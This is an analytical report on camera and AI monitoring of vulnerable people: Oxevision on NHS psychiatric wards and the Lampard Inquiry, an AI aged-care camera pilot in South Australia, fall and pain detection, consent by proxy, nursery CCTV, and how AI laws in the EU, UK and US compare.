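Williamson reports that the company originally marketed Oxevision for places of detention, including police custody and prisons. According to Stop Oxevision's *Whose job is it anyway?* (2026), the system came into mental health services about ten years ago. The campaign also says that NHS England, which oversees the health service, first heard concerns about it more than five and a half years before October 2026, so by spring 2021.

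Elise Sebastian, a 16-year-old patient at the St Aubyn Centre in Colchester, died in April 2021. A member of staff should have been with her. The BBC's *Grave concerns over patient safety system in mental health units* reports evidence from her inquest that the alert system for her bedroom was on mute and that she was alone for 28 minutes. The coroner heard that EPUT, which ran the unit, had since changed the alert system.

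The camera was a second safeguard for Elise, because someone should have been in the room. Removing it would not have put anyone there. But if staff felt able to leave because they expected the system to call them back, the camera made their absence more likely. The muted alert does not show whether they relied on the system in this way.

Sophie Alderman, 27, killed herself in August 2022 at Rochford Hospital in Essex while Oxevision was monitoring her. Her mother, Tammy Smith, told the press that the trust had no clear record that Sophie understood the camera or consented to it. Sophie's illness made her uncomfortable around cameras and afraid of being spied on, and Smith believes the monitoring added to her paranoia. If so, the camera worsened the illness that the ward was treating. Smith also spoke of "an alert that no-one answered", Hits Radio reported. This account is Smith's and not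 a coroner's finding.

The public inquiry into deaths in Essex later heard that staff on some wards muted alerts or turned the volume down. It also heard that five EPUT patients monitored by Oxevision died by suicide or unexpectedly over two years. EconoTimes cautions that this figure does not show that the system caused the deaths. Judging whether monitored patients were less safe would require knowing how many patients were monitored and how often similar patients died elsewhere.

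The evidence about muting is more useful because it describes a fault that a hospital can find and fix. The software could record each time somebody muted an alert and for how long, and a manager could review the list the next morning. EPUT's exhibits to the inquiry include a monthly usage report from the company, according to the Lampard Inquiry's *Hearing Day 27 Evidence* (2025). Such a report would be a good place to include the number of muted alerts on each ward.

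### A letter, a review and a set of principles

Trusts kept adopting the system after the first warnings. North East London NHS Foundation Trust told the Lampard Inquiry that it began a pilot in June 2021 in the seclusion suite of a men's psychiatric intensive care unit, and then decided to use Oxevision on its inpatient wards. A seclusion suite was a poor place to test whether patients would accept a camera.

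NHS England wrote to trusts about the technology in 2023, about two years after it first heard concerns. Stop Oxevision's members say they began working on the issue in June of that year. They collected first-hand accounts from wards and told the Lampard Inquiry that they were also concerned about CCTV and body-worn cameras. They also reviewed how trusts were using Oxevision. NHS England then followed up with trusts and referred ten of them to the CQC.

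In February 2025, nearly four years after the first warnings, NHS England published principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient care. The principles are guidance, so trusts still had to turn them into rules for their own wards and check that staff complied. EPUT made Oxevision opt-in only in 2026, after an ombudsman had ruled against it.

### The inquiry waits for the trust

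The Lampard Inquiry, chaired by Baroness Kate Lampard, covers more than 2,000 deaths between 2000 and 2023. It planned to hear evidence about Oxevision on 14 May 2025. At the end of the previous week, EPUT submitted a witness statement describing "very substantial changes" to its use of the system. Lawyers had less than three working days to review the statement. The BBC's *Inquiry 'extremely dissatisfied' with health trust* reports Lampard's reaction and EPUT's apology. In the inquiry's *Hearing Schedule Update* (2025), Lampard postponed the evidence and said EPUT would still have to answer questions about how it used Oxevision.

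The postponement lasted five months. EPUT's changes may well have helped patients, but rewriting a hospital's rules days before a hearing also makes the old rules harder to examine.

The hearings resumed on 13 October 2025. Counsel to the inquiry asked Laura Cozens, head of patient safety at LIO, the company behind Oxevision, whether filming a patient 24 hours a day was a very significant invasion of privacy. She answered, "Possibly, yes". She also accepted that the system might not suit everyone and said patients needed a proper explanation of it. A spokesperson for EPUT told the BBC that the trust always used Oxevision alongside clinical assessment and with patients' consent.

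The trust was less confident when it gave evidence the next day. NSUN reports that EPUT admitted a "possibility" of misuse, both on its own wards and at every other trust with the system. According to Stop Oxevision, a 2025 assurance review of how EPUT obtained consent for Oxevision had given only "limited assurance". Auditors usually use that term to mean that the controls have significant weaknesses.

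In December 2025 lawyers for patients and bereaved families asked Lampard to make interim recommendations, which an inquiry can issue before its final report. One firm, Hodge Jones & Allen, raised the urgent need for consent. Counsel instructed by another firm, Bindmans, asked her to tell EPUT to "safely halt" the use of Oxevision in patients' bedrooms within three months, and Hodge Jones & Allen supported this request.

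Lampard postponed her decision. In the Lampard Inquiry's *Chair’s Response to Submissions Made on 8 December 2025* (2026), she wrote that she had to balance urgency against the need for firm evidence. Both firms had themselves suggested that the inquiry obtain more evidence on Oxevision. She also wrote that EPUT and others had been slow to supply material, and that she had issued EPUT with a section 21 notice, which legally requires disclosure. Only five of the 583 requests for information that the inquiry had sent by then were section 21 notices.

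### Miss B's complaint

The ombudsman's decision to uphold part of Miss B's complaint came out in spring 2026, while the inquiry was still gathering that evidence. The ombudsman found failings over consent, information and records, and over a camera that staff left on after she objected. The BBC's *NHS trust criticised for remote patient monitoring* reports that she said the "frightening" cameras had made her even more unwell. The ombudsman found that the monitoring had also undermined her trust.

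The £925 that EPUT had to pay her was a trivial sum for the hospital, less than the cost of running Oxevision on an average ward for twelve days at the price used in the system's economic model. More importantly, the ombudsman also required EPUT to change the latest version of its Oxevision policy, so the "very substantial changes" of the year before had not been enough. The trust had been revising its operating procedure, as the documents disclosed by the Lampard Inquiry include versions 10 and 12.

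EPUT then carried out what it called a rapid review. According to Stop Oxevision's summary of board minutes, it set out options to pause the system or continue with immediate controls. The trust continued but made the camera opt-in, and commissioned a wider review of the technology.

One complaint had therefore changed the starting position for every patient EPUT might monitor in a bedroom. But the ombudsman could not use it to settle whether the system was worth having, because it was judging how the trust had treated one patient. If staff had explained the camera well, got her agreement and kept good notes, the ombudsman might have found little to uphold.

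### The 2026 hearings

The Lampard Inquiry returned to Oxevision in July 2026. Over three weeks of hearings, which also covered other subjects, it took evidence about the system from EPUT staff, bereaved families, a consultant mental health nurse and two statisticians. Four other trusts gave evidence only in writing, so the families' lawyers could not question them about what happened on their wards.

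The chair of the Lampard Inquiry then devoted its October hearing to interim recommendations on resuscitation and the use of technology to observe patients (*October 2026 Hearing*, 2026). Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks* (2026) reports that she would make recommendations if she found problems that "might pose an urgent risk to patient safety". She added that the evidence could affect mental health units throughout the country.

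On 20 October, lawyers for the families asked her to recommend suspending or ending the use of the system. By early December, a year after the lawyers first asked for an interim recommendation, none had been reported. Without one, the inquiry's advice on the cameras will come after its closing hearings, which are due in June 2027.

Lampard has reasons to be careful. The studies of Oxevision are too weak to show much about its benefits or dangers. If a ward relies on it, switching it off without adding staff could put patients at risk, which is presumably why counsel asked for a safe halt over three months. But waiting for more evidence leaves the cameras running on wards where patients may object to them and staff may still be muting the alerts.

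Even if the inquiry recommended stopping, trusts could keep using the cameras. Ireton, a legal scholar, explains in a briefing for the inquiry that its recommendations are not binding and that nobody has to respond to them formally. The health ombudsman cannot enforce its recommendations either, yet EPUT changed its policy within months. A public recommendation from Lampard would probably put at least as much pressure on trusts, though perhaps less on those outside Essex.

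### Who found each problem

| Problem | Who brought it to light | What followed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts adopting bedroom cameras without national guidance | People who warned NHS England by spring 2021 | Letter to trusts in 2023; principles in February 2025 | About two years to the letter, nearly four to the principles |
| Muted alert before Elise Sebastian's death, April 2021 | Witnesses at her inquest | EPUT changed its alert system | No date reported |
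| No clear record of consent for Sophie Alderman, who died in August 2022 | Her mother | EPUT's opt-in rule | More than three and a half years after her death |
| Poor practice at other trusts | Stop Oxevision's review | NHS England referred ten trusts to the CQC | No outcome reported |
| Weak procedures for consent at EPUT | An assurance review in 2025 and Miss B | EPUT's opt-in rule | Between a few months and a little over a year after the assurance review |

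Patients, relatives and campaigners found most of these problems. In this case, inspectors appear only as the recipients of ten names from NHS England. They may have raised concerns on individual wards that never became public, but the case includes nothing like the Dutch inspectors' discovery of three errors in a risk score that nobody had complained about.

The assurance review shows that a professional could find the consent problem without a complaint. EPUT had that warning in 2025 but did not move to opt-in until the ombudsman had ruled against it. Novara Media reported in January 2026 that an NHS trust had spent more than £2.4 million on Oxevision despite an internal report that found major problems with the technology and the company. Managers can ignore an internal report more easily than a published decision that names the hospital and orders it to pay a patient.

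The case probably makes the system of correction look more effective than it is, because psychiatric patients are better placed to campaign than most people in closed institutions. Many recover, go home and can then organise, read board papers and speak to journalists. Some trusts also use Oxevision on dementia wards, where patients seldom recover enough to do any of this.

### Did the regulators pass responsibility on?

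Stop Oxevision accuses regulators and national bodies of passing responsibility to one another, avoiding a clear position or saying nothing at all. It made the point in October 2026 by publishing a mock invoice to NHS England for 40 months of unpaid work, listing the hours as "inestimable". Hat Porter had already told the inquiry that disabled people with experience of these wards were doing this work because nobody else was, and that it exposed them to very distressing material. Porter called this "not a sustainable way to be doing this".

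Some official bodies did respond. NHS England sent its letter, followed it up and published its principles. The CQC commissioned a rapid review of the research. It also produced a brief guide on contactless digital monitoring to tell inspectors what to look for. The guide is among the inquiry's exhibits.

The campaign also gives NHS England some grudging credit. It says the evidence in October 2026 revealed how much the campaign's own work had influenced the 2023 letter, the follow-up with trusts and the ten referrals. This is the campaign's reading of testimony from a body it has fought for years, but the order of events supports it, since the referrals came after the campaign's review. The charge that national bodies relied on patients to do their checking is therefore stronger than the charge that they did nothing. NHS England could have asked every trust the same questions in 2021, and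 would have got answers much more easily than a group of volunteers did.

The ten referrals could be evidence for either side. The CQC can inspect and prosecute hospitals, so it made sense for NHS England to send it the names of trusts whose practice looked poor. But NHS England was handing the problem to an inspectorate that had fallen far behind with its own work. Knowing what the CQC did about the ten trusts would help settle which description is fairer.

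In June 2026 Williamson reported that another regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had begun investigating the company behind Oxevision after campaigners asked it to examine how the company collects, uses and keeps patients' data. The ICO enforces data protection law and, unlike the CQC, has direct power over companies that handle patients' data. In October Hits Radio mentioned the campaign's request but not an investigation, and there has been no report of a finding. If the ICO decided the filming was unlawful, it could order the company or the trusts to stop, which neither the ombudsman nor the inquiry can do.

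Much of what looks like avoiding responsibility may come from how the work is divided. The ombudsman considered Miss B's treatment, the ICO considers data, the CQC inspects hospitals, and NHS England issues guidance. Each could do its own job properly without anyone deciding whether hospitals should film patients in their bedrooms at all. That does not excuse a delay of several years, because any of these bodies could have said publicly that nobody was responsible for deciding.

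The Department of Health and Social Care asked Lampard for permission to talk to NHS England before the October hearing so that they could consider the evidence and any interim recommendations together. She agreed, which may help a little, but she kept each of them responsible for its own evidence and reserved the right to question them separately if they disagreed. The charity INQUEST has asked for a more permanent measure, an independent body to investigate deaths in mental health care.

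### Stop, ask for consent, or keep the cameras

The families' lawyers want trusts to stop using the system, but for different reasons. Peter Mant, who represents more than 70 bereaved families, argued that staff had used remote monitoring in place of visits to patients. Smith had told the inquiry much the same about her daughter's care: "It actually takes away human interaction." Brenda Campbell, who represents other families, focused on privacy. If hospitals could prove that nurses visited as often as before, Mant's argument would be much weaker but Campbell's would not, because a camera in a bedroom intrudes on the patient however often nurses visit.

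LIO wants hospitals to keep using the system as a safety aid. It told Williamson that unmonitored bedrooms on acute psychiatric wards create "immediate, severe risks", and that the technology gives staff the awareness they need to save lives. However, staff check on patients at intervals, so bedrooms without cameras are not unmonitored. The company's argument is stronger for the time between checks. A nurse who looks in every 15 minutes can miss something that begins a minute after she leaves, and an alert could bring her back in time if the software detects the problem and nobody has muted the alert.

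A third approach is to allow the camera only for a patient who clinically needs it and consents to it. EPUT's opt-in rule provides for consent. Rachel Harger, the Bindmans solicitor who represents Stop Oxevision, told Williamson that "consent is not a cure-all". In her view, patients can give meaningful consent only to something that is clinically justified and properly explained. If a hospital has no clear, evidence-based reason to film patients around the clock, asking for their agreement risks becoming a formality.

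Medicine already works this way in other areas. A surgeon should not perform a useless operation just because the patient has signed the consent form. The signature records the patient's decision, but the surgeon still needs a separate reason to offer the operation.

Harger's argument rules out putting a camera in every bedroom and then collecting signatures, but not every use of the camera, even though the research has not shown that Oxevision makes wards safer on average. Suppose a patient has a chest infection, and staff need to check his breathing several times a night. He sleeps badly when they come in with a torch and would rather have the camera. He has a specific reason to use it and can say yes or no, and staff could turn it off when the infection clears. The same reason would not justify a camera for a patient who is on the ward because of depression and doesn't need overnight breathing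 checks, even if she agreed to it.

Consent is also hard to give freely on a locked ward. A detained patient knows that the staff asking for consent also influence when she may go out and when she goes home, so she may agree to seem cooperative. She may also have been in crisis when she agreed, so staff would need to ask again when she is calmer. A record of when the camera was on would let her check that staff had turned it off when she asked.

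The opt-in rule is hardest to apply to people who lack the capacity to decide, including many patients on dementia wards. Cozens told the inquiry that the system had helped to prevent falls on these wards. If staff follow the rule strictly, cameras must stay off for patients who cannot decide, even if a patient falls every week. If a relative or doctor may agree on a patient's behalf, a patient who finds the camera frightening may have no way to tell anyone.

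## Trials of AI and cameras in care homes and residential schools

A resident who cannot tell anyone that a camera frightens her probably cannot report a carer who hits her either. Supporters of cameras in care homes argue that recordings can provide the evidence she cannot give. For a recording to reveal an assault, a person has to watch it or software has to pick out the right few seconds. South Australia ran a trial that relied on software.

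### The South Australian pilot

The trial came after relatives had caught abuse on hidden cameras, according to HR Career's *Aged care AI slammed*. Under the first plan, people would watch the footage. Frank Pangallo, a critic of the project, told the Parliament of South Australia (2022) that the government had chosen Care Protect, a company that supplies monitored CCTV, to put cameras in residents' bedrooms in at least five state-owned homes. Care Protect withdrew because it thought the project endangered its intellectual property, and the trial shrank to two small homes. National Seniors Australia's *Aged care CCTV trial ‘failures’ reported* describes the replacement as an AI system rather than one monitored by people.

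The pilot ran for 12 months from March 2021. According to SA Health, the state health department, the sites were the aged care service at Mount Pleasant District Hospital and Northgate House, a specialist mental health service that had taken in residents from Oakden. The department wanted to know whether this kind of surveillance was acceptable and workable, and hired the consultancy PwC to evaluate the pilot. Crikey (2022) reported that the system was also supposed to help stop abuse and neglect.

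Cameras and microphones covered bedrooms and common areas. According to SEN News, the software looked for falls, calls for help and unusual body movements, and sent each alert to operators at an independent monitoring centre. Using operators who did not work for the home was a sensible protection against a cover-up, but they saw only what the software flagged, and they reported it by telephone to the carers on shift.

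Calibrating the system took four months, which shortened the active trial. In a summary for the Parliament of South Australia (2022), the health minister said that about 12,000 alerts at the two sites were not verified as true events. The technology could not tell events of concern from ordinary movements and sounds. In the final months staff were unable to respond to the alerts, and at least once they did not respond to an alert about a resident who had fallen.

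iTnews' *South Australia's aged care AI trial produced 12,000 false alarms* reports that the expected number of false alerts was ten a day, and that the average was about three times that. Staff crouching down set off many of them. If each alert took a carer five minutes (an invented figure), 33 alerts a day would use up nearly three hours of care.

The minister called all 12,000 alerts false, but they were unverified, and some may have been for real falls that nobody went to check. Even so, most must have been false. *Falls in the nursing home* (Rubenstein, Josephson and Robbins, 1994) reports an average of about 1.5 falls per bed a year, which suggests roughly 86 falls among the two sites' 57 residents. If the system had caught every one, only about one alert in 140 would have been for a real fall. The rarity of real events causes the same problem in prison call monitoring, where most flagged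 calls are innocent.

In the one missed fall that the minister described, the software detected the fall, but the carers, who had answered so many false alerts, did not come. A laboratory test of the software would have scored this case as a success. The minister's summary does not include the number of falls that the software failed to detect. Counting those would require a separate record of falls.

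Crikey reported that PwC found no evidence that the system had improved or worsened care at the two sites. With 57 residents and less than a year of full operation, the pilot could have missed a moderate effect in either direction, and it had almost no chance of measuring an effect on something as rare as assault. The federal health department said that residents, families and staff had broadly accepted the cameras, according to HR Career. That acceptance does not show that the system worked. The government switched the system off but left the cameras in place, so a resident looking at one would not know that it had stopped recording.

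### Falls, sounds and pain

A later pilot of fall sensors in English care homes had fewer problems with alerts, but its benefits were also hard to establish. Cornwall Council found that falls and fall-related ambulance calls were already declining across the county before the pilot began. The pilot homes followed the same trend through 2024, and the council concluded that any direct effect of the sensors was "at best modest".

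The council saw promising signs in several homes that used the same ceiling-mounted system. Three had one fall each during their trials and one had none. Results like these can easily arise by chance. If ten homes each expected three falls during a trial, about two of them would record one fall or none even if the sensors had no effect. Hospital admissions after falls also declined slightly once sensors were running in all the homes, but the council cautioned that the numbers were small.

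The best randomised evidence comes from hospitals using much simpler equipment. In *Effects of an Intervention to Increase Bed Alarm Use to Prevent Falls in Hospitalized Patients*, Shorr and colleagues (2012) randomised 16 nursing units with 27,672 patients. Half the units received training and support to use alarms that sound when a patient leaves the bed. Those units used the alarms far more, but their patients fell and injured themselves about as often as patients in the other units. An AI camera might give an earlier or more accurate warning than these alarms, but a nurse would still have to be free to come, and a patient can fall within seconds of standing up.

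Detecting falls after they happen is a more modest aim than preventing them, and more achievable. An alert comes too late to prevent a broken hip, but it can spare a resident several hours on the floor. A trial could measure this benefit by recording how long each resident lay there before someone arrived.

Sound monitoring systems usually learn, or are given, a normal noise level for a room and alert staff when a sound exceeds it. At night, this can replace some checks in which a carer opens the door and wakes the resident. The South Australian system used microphones as well as cameras, and it handled ordinary sounds poorly. Dementia makes monitoring harder because some residents call out for much of the night. If staff raise the threshold for such a resident, the system may not alert them when she calls out in pain. It also will not detect a resident who suffers quietly.

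Software for assessing pain has better accuracy figures. In *Pain Assessment in Dementia* (2017), Atee, Hoti and colleagues tested a phone app, now sold as PainChek, on 40 residents of Australian care homes with moderate to severe dementia. The app uses the phone's camera to detect nine facial movements linked to pain, such as a lowered brow. The carer then answers questions about 33 other signs, including groaning, guarding part of the body and resisting care. In 353 paired assessments, the app's scores correlated closely with those from the Abbey Pain Scale, a paper checklist (the correlation was 0.88, where 1 would be perfect).

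That result shows that the app agrees with the paper checklist, which also depends on a carer's observations. Neither can be compared directly with what the resident feels. Because the carer supplies most of the items, the correlation is also weak evidence of how well the facial analysis works alone. Atee and colleagues had developed the app, and they did not test whether residents ended up in less pain. A trial to test that would have to record whether a nurse looked for a cause after each high score, what treatment the resident received, and whether she then slept, ate and moved more easily.

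An app like this could still help a resident who cannot complain. Regular scores might show that her pain rises every time staff wash her. They could not show whether the cause was arthritis or rough handling, but they would give a nurse a reason to attend the next wash.

### Consent by proxy

Someone else may have to decide whether a resident with advanced dementia will have a camera in her bedroom. In South Australia, 41 of the 57 residents or their guardians (72%) agreed to the bedroom devices, according to InnovationAus' *‘Botched’ aged care AI camera trial generates 12,000 false alerts*. That is close to the consent rates on the psychiatric wards in Coventry, but it combines residents who decided for themselves with those whose guardians decided, which are different kinds of agreement. SEN News reported that residents could opt in or out at any time, but a resident who depends on a guardian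 would need the guardian to notice that she had changed her mind.

A proxy usually has to choose what the resident would have wanted, or what is best for her if nobody knows. Researchers have tested how well relatives can predict a patient's wishes by asking patients who can still speak what treatment they would want in an imagined illness, and asking their relatives to guess the answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies. The proxies were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

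Those questions were about medical treatment, so accuracy about cameras could be higher or lower. If it were the same and guardians had decided for 30 of the South Australian residents (an invented figure), they would have chosen wrongly for about ten, leaving some with a camera they did not want and others without one they would have liked.

*Quality of life of people with dementia in residential care homes* (Hoe, Hancock and colleagues, 2006) compared more than 100 residents' ratings of their own lives with ratings by staff. Residents who were depressed or anxious rated their lives as worse, while staff gave lower ratings to residents who were more dependent or whose behaviour was harder to manage. A carer might therefore judge that a bedroom camera has improved a resident's life because she falls and wanders less, and overlook that she has become more anxious. Since the residents in this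 study could rate their own lives, a home should try asking residents before it turns to a proxy.

When a resident cannot say whether she accepts a camera, staff can treat her behaviour as evidence. The home could switch the camera on for a week and off for a week, several times, and have someone who does not know when it is on record how she sleeps and whether she seems distressed. If she covers the lens, turns her bed away from it or starts to undress in the bathroom, she may be refusing as clearly as she can, and a relative's consent should not override that.

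A decision about cameras in a bedroom also does not apply to the rest of the building. The South Australian pilot had cameras in common areas, where a resident could opt out only by not using the lounge. Visitors and other residents' relatives had the same choice.

### Cameras that families install

The best evidence that cameras can document abuse comes from hidden cameras without AI. In 2011 Jane Worroll, worried about her mother's treatment at a London care home, hid a camera in her room. It recorded a carer, Jonathan Aquino, hitting her mother, who had dementia, and a court jailed him in 2012. In 2015 Noleen Hausler hid a camera in her father's room at an Adelaide nursing home. It recorded a carer assaulting him, and a court convicted the carer. The home's managers had told Hausler that her filming might have broken the law.

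In both cases the resident could not have given a convincing account, and without the footage there would have been only a relative's suspicion and a carer's denial. Finding the abuse also depended on a daughter who already suspected something, filmed one room and watched the recording with that suspicion in mind. She also controlled the footage, unlike the parents of residents at the Judge Rotenberg Center, where the school held the video.

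These cases don't show how often a family camera finds abuse, because a family that films for a month and sees only decent care has no reason to call a reporter. Residents can also object to a camera that a relative controls. A mother may not want her son to watch a carer change her underwear, even if he is the person she trusts most.

### Evidence from classrooms and nurseries

No well-known trial has tested AI monitoring in a residential school or children's home. The nearest evidence is on cameras, mostly without AI, in day schools and nurseries. Children there go home every evening, so their parents may notice a bruise or a change in mood the same day, which parents of boarders cannot do.

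Texas passed a law in 2015 that requires schools to install cameras with sound in certain special-education classrooms if a parent, a staff member or the school board asks for them. Many pupils in these rooms cannot describe what happened at school. The law forbids schools to monitor the footage regularly or continually, or to use it to evaluate teachers. Parents may see it once somebody has reported an incident involving their child. These limits protect teachers from constant scrutiny, but they also mean the footage helps settle complaints and does little to uncover unreported harm. Software that scanned every lesson for signs of abuse would probably conflict with the ban on continual monitoring.

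In England the debate concerns children up to the age of five. In December 2025 the education secretary announced an expert panel to review cameras and digital devices in nurseries, a minister told MPs (Parallel Parliament, *Nurseries and Early Years Providers*, 2026). Abuse by nursery workers prompted the panel, according to *Letter from Minister Smith to Lord Storey OPQ*. Victims this young can tell an investigator very little. *Nursery abuser cleared by council-overseen inquiry three years before arrest* (Eichler, 2026) reported that an investigation overseen by Camden council had cleared a man whom a court later jailed for abusing young girls.

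Footage might help in an abuse investigation if it still exists. NDNA, an association of nurseries, noted that questions about missing or overwritten recordings came up repeatedly after the Chan nursery abuse case. Many systems record over old footage after a few weeks, but a small child may take months to tell anyone about abuse, or may never tell.

The Department for Education's *Digital devices and CCTV use in early years independent report* (2026), published on 3 December, gives the recommendations of a panel that considered whether video surveillance should be mandatory, what its benefits and limits are, and what safeguards digital devices need. The panel's remit covered childminders and school nurseries but not reception classes or residential schools, where a disabled teenager may be as unable to report abuse as a young child. On the same day, the department published *Using video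 surveillance in early years settings* (2026), guidance for nurseries that already have cameras. It plans to expand this guidance after a pilot, so it evidently still considers how to use cameras well an open question.

Australia ran a much larger national assessment from April to June 2026, with more than 300 nurseries and preschools taking part, according to the Australian Department of Education's *National CCTV assessment*. In an earlier version of its page, the department said that there was no clear evidence either way on whether CCTV makes a difference, and that few studies had examined its effect on preventing or investigating crimes against children.

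The Australian Department of Education's *Nation-wide Assessment of CCTV in ECEC Settings* (2025), a briefing for nurseries, explains that the assessment would not seek to determine whether the number of incidents falls, which is the largest part of that gap. It would look at costs, effects on staff, ways of managing footage and parents' sense of safety, which could improve even if their children were no safer. One planned option was continuous AI monitoring, with staff recording accurate alerts and false positives for each type of harm. These figures would be very useful, especially if somebody outside the nursery checked them, because the staff judging the alerts would be the same staff who were on camera.

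The overall finding was that nurseries need support to make their CCTV effective. Governments have agreed to write national guidance by the end of June 2027, and the federal government will offer A$11.5 million in grants to small nonprofit providers that want cameras. Participation will be voluntary.

The briefing also makes it possible to estimate what human reviewers could find. In one option, staff would review about four hours of footage a week. A nursery with five cameras that opens for 50 hours a week produces 250 hours of footage, so staff would see 1.6% of it. If a worker abused a child in view of a camera for a minute or so once a week, a reviewer who sampled at random would have a little over an even chance of seeing it at least once in a year. The reviewer would not see any abuse that happened where no camera covered it.

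AI could improve those odds without sending alarms. Software could pick out 25 of the 250 hours, perhaps those when one adult is alone with a child. If those hours contained half of all abuse, a reviewer who spent four hours on that footage would have an 8% chance of catching a given incident, five times as high as before. The software would not need to recognise abuse, and a wrong choice would waste a few minutes of a reviewer's time rather than call a carer away from a child.

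Footage can be stolen or misused. *Why Australia needs to be very careful about its CCTV trial*, by Brocki, Phillips and Price, cites hackers' theft of data from a London nursery chain. Losing recordings of small children in a changing area would be far worse than losing names and addresses. Keeping cameras out of such places protects children from thieves and voyeurs, but it also leaves some of the rooms where abuse is most likely unmonitored.

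### Why abuse is harder to detect than a fall

Abuse is harder to detect than a fall because it has no typical appearance. A fall usually ends with a person on the floor, and even then the South Australian software mistook crouching carers for falls. A carer who holds a resident's wrists may be hurting her or stopping her from pulling out a catheter, and an observer may need to know both people to tell which.

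| Event | What software could measure | Innocent events that look similar | How a trial could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | A person on the floor | A carer crouching, a resident sitting down heavily | Staged falls; hospital and ambulance records |
| Neglect | Time on the floor, or hours without a visit | A resident who wants to be left alone | Staff rotas, call-bell logs, random checks of footage |
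| Assault or rough handling | Sudden contact, cries | Help with dressing, a resident resisting a wash | Actors; outsiders who review random footage |
| Verbal abuse | Raised voices, particular words | Speaking loudly to a deaf resident | Recordings that outsiders have rated |

Developers also have far fewer examples of abuse than of falls to train on. They can film volunteers falling onto mats, and homes record falls every week, but few homes hold labelled recordings of assaults. Actors could stage some, but real abusers may behave differently, particularly if they know where the camera is, and may try to avoid detection, which volunteers in staged falls don't do.

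These systems also depend on staff cooperation. Most carers want to know when a resident has fallen, so they have a reason to answer the alert and to correct the software when it is wrong. A carer who has just hit a resident would dismiss an alert about the assault, and a loyal colleague might do the same. A system that learned from those responses would gradually stop flagging assaults.

Cameras might prevent some abuse because staff know about them, but neither the South Australian pilot nor the Australian nursery assessment could establish this. A trial would need many homes. It could not rely on their incident reports, because cameras can lead staff to record more incidents, as they can on psychiatric wards. Confidential interviews and medical examinations for unexplained injuries would be better measures, because neither depends on the camera.

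Field trials so far give some evidence that AI can detect falls, very little that it can prevent them, and none that it can detect abuse. Where recordings did expose abuse in care homes, a suspicious relative was watching them. Neglect may be the most promising target for software, because much of it can be measured as time. An ordinary fall detector that logged how long each resident lay on the floor would have recorded the "floor time" at Oakden without relying on the staff. A weekly copy of the log could have gone to someone outside the facility.

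## What laws and official standards require

Few care homes would send such a log to an outsider unless a law required it. Laws and standards on AI differ in how much they rely on the subject to trigger oversight, and five questions help compare them. Must somebody tell the subject about the system? Can another person complain on the subject's behalf? Can an outside body inspect the system without waiting for a complaint? Must the operator or vendor report harm? Can anyone order the system stopped?

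### Four texts and their legal force

In October 2024, European governments adopted the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2024)5 of the Committee of Ministers to member States*. It covers AI in prisons and probation services, but not in psychiatric hospitals or care homes. It is guidance, so governments do not have to follow it.

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, although most of the duties that matter here have not started yet.

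In the United States, the White House budget director's memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) sets rules for federal agencies' use of AI. The rules bind the Federal Bureau of Prisons and ICE, but not state prisons, local jails or private nursing homes. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a prisoner cannot sue an agency for breaking it.

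The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its advice to the UK government in September 2026. The government has promised a response but has not yet committed to any of the recommendations.

| | Council of Europe recommendation | EU AI Act | US federal memorandum | UK commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Guidance | Binding law, partly still to start | Binding on federal agencies | Advice |
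| Must somebody tell the subject? | Yes, in general terms | For some systems, mostly from December 2027 | No | Yes, as an "expectation" |
| Can someone else complain? | Not mentioned | Yes, anyone | Anyone may send feedback, "where appropriate" | Already possible for medical devices |
| Can an outside body inspect unprompted? | Yes, at regular intervals | Yes | No, the reviewer works for the agency | Continuous monitoring after sale |
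| Must anyone report harm? | No | Vendors, for serious incidents | No | More reporting by manufacturers |
| Can anyone order a stop? | No named body | Yes, national authorities | The agency must stop AI that breaks the rules | Stronger powers for the regulator |

### What the EU law covers, and when

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, imposes duties on a longer list of "high-risk" uses, and leaves most others largely alone.

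One ban covers AI that exploits people's vulnerability because of their age, disability or social or economic situation. It applies only if the system seriously distorts their behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm, even if the vendor did not intend this. The ban would seldom apply to a bedroom camera, which monitors people but is not designed to influence them. It might apply to a chatbot that got a prisoner with an intellectual disability to make damaging admissions. Another ban stops schools from using AI to read pupils' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, but prisons and hospitals may still use AI to read the emotions of prisoners and patients.

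The high-risk list includes emotion recognition and several law enforcement uses, such as scoring a person's risk of reoffending. The Act's definition of law enforcement includes carrying out criminal sentences, so it covers prisons. The list does not include fall detectors in care homes or sleep monitors on psychiatric wards. These can still count as high-risk if they are medical devices that need outside approval before sale, but the people they monitor then have fewer rights than people subject to systems on the list.

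The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, and the postponement became law on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amendments. The Act's bans stayed in force, and most transparency duties kept their August 2026 date, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

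| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on exploiting vulnerability and on reading emotions in schools |
| 2 August 2026 | Complaints to national authorities; duty to tell people about emotion recognition |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as prison risk scores |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
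| 2 August 2030 | Duties for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

The last row affects many institutions because they already own these systems. A high-risk system that is on the market before its start date is exempt from the duties unless its design later changes significantly. Public authorities lose this exemption in 2030, but private operators keep it. A company that runs care homes could therefore buy a monitoring system in 2027 and use the same design under the exemption indefinitely.

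### Telling the subject

From December 2027, operators in the EU must tell people when a listed high-risk system makes decisions about them or helps staff to make them. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can also ask what part the AI played. Neither right covers a medical device that is high-risk only by the second route. Prisoners may be told less, because a separate data protection law governs what prisons must disclose, and it allows governments to let prisons delay or withhold information, for instance to protect an investigation.

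The Council of Europe recommends that prison services and their vendors be open with the people whose data they use, and able to explain a system's logic "at a reasonable level". It gives the most specific right to reasons to staff, who should be able to learn why AI contributed to a decision about their recruitment or career. A prisoner whose score keeps him in a stricter wing should get a human review and a way to complain, but he gets no equally specific right to reasons.

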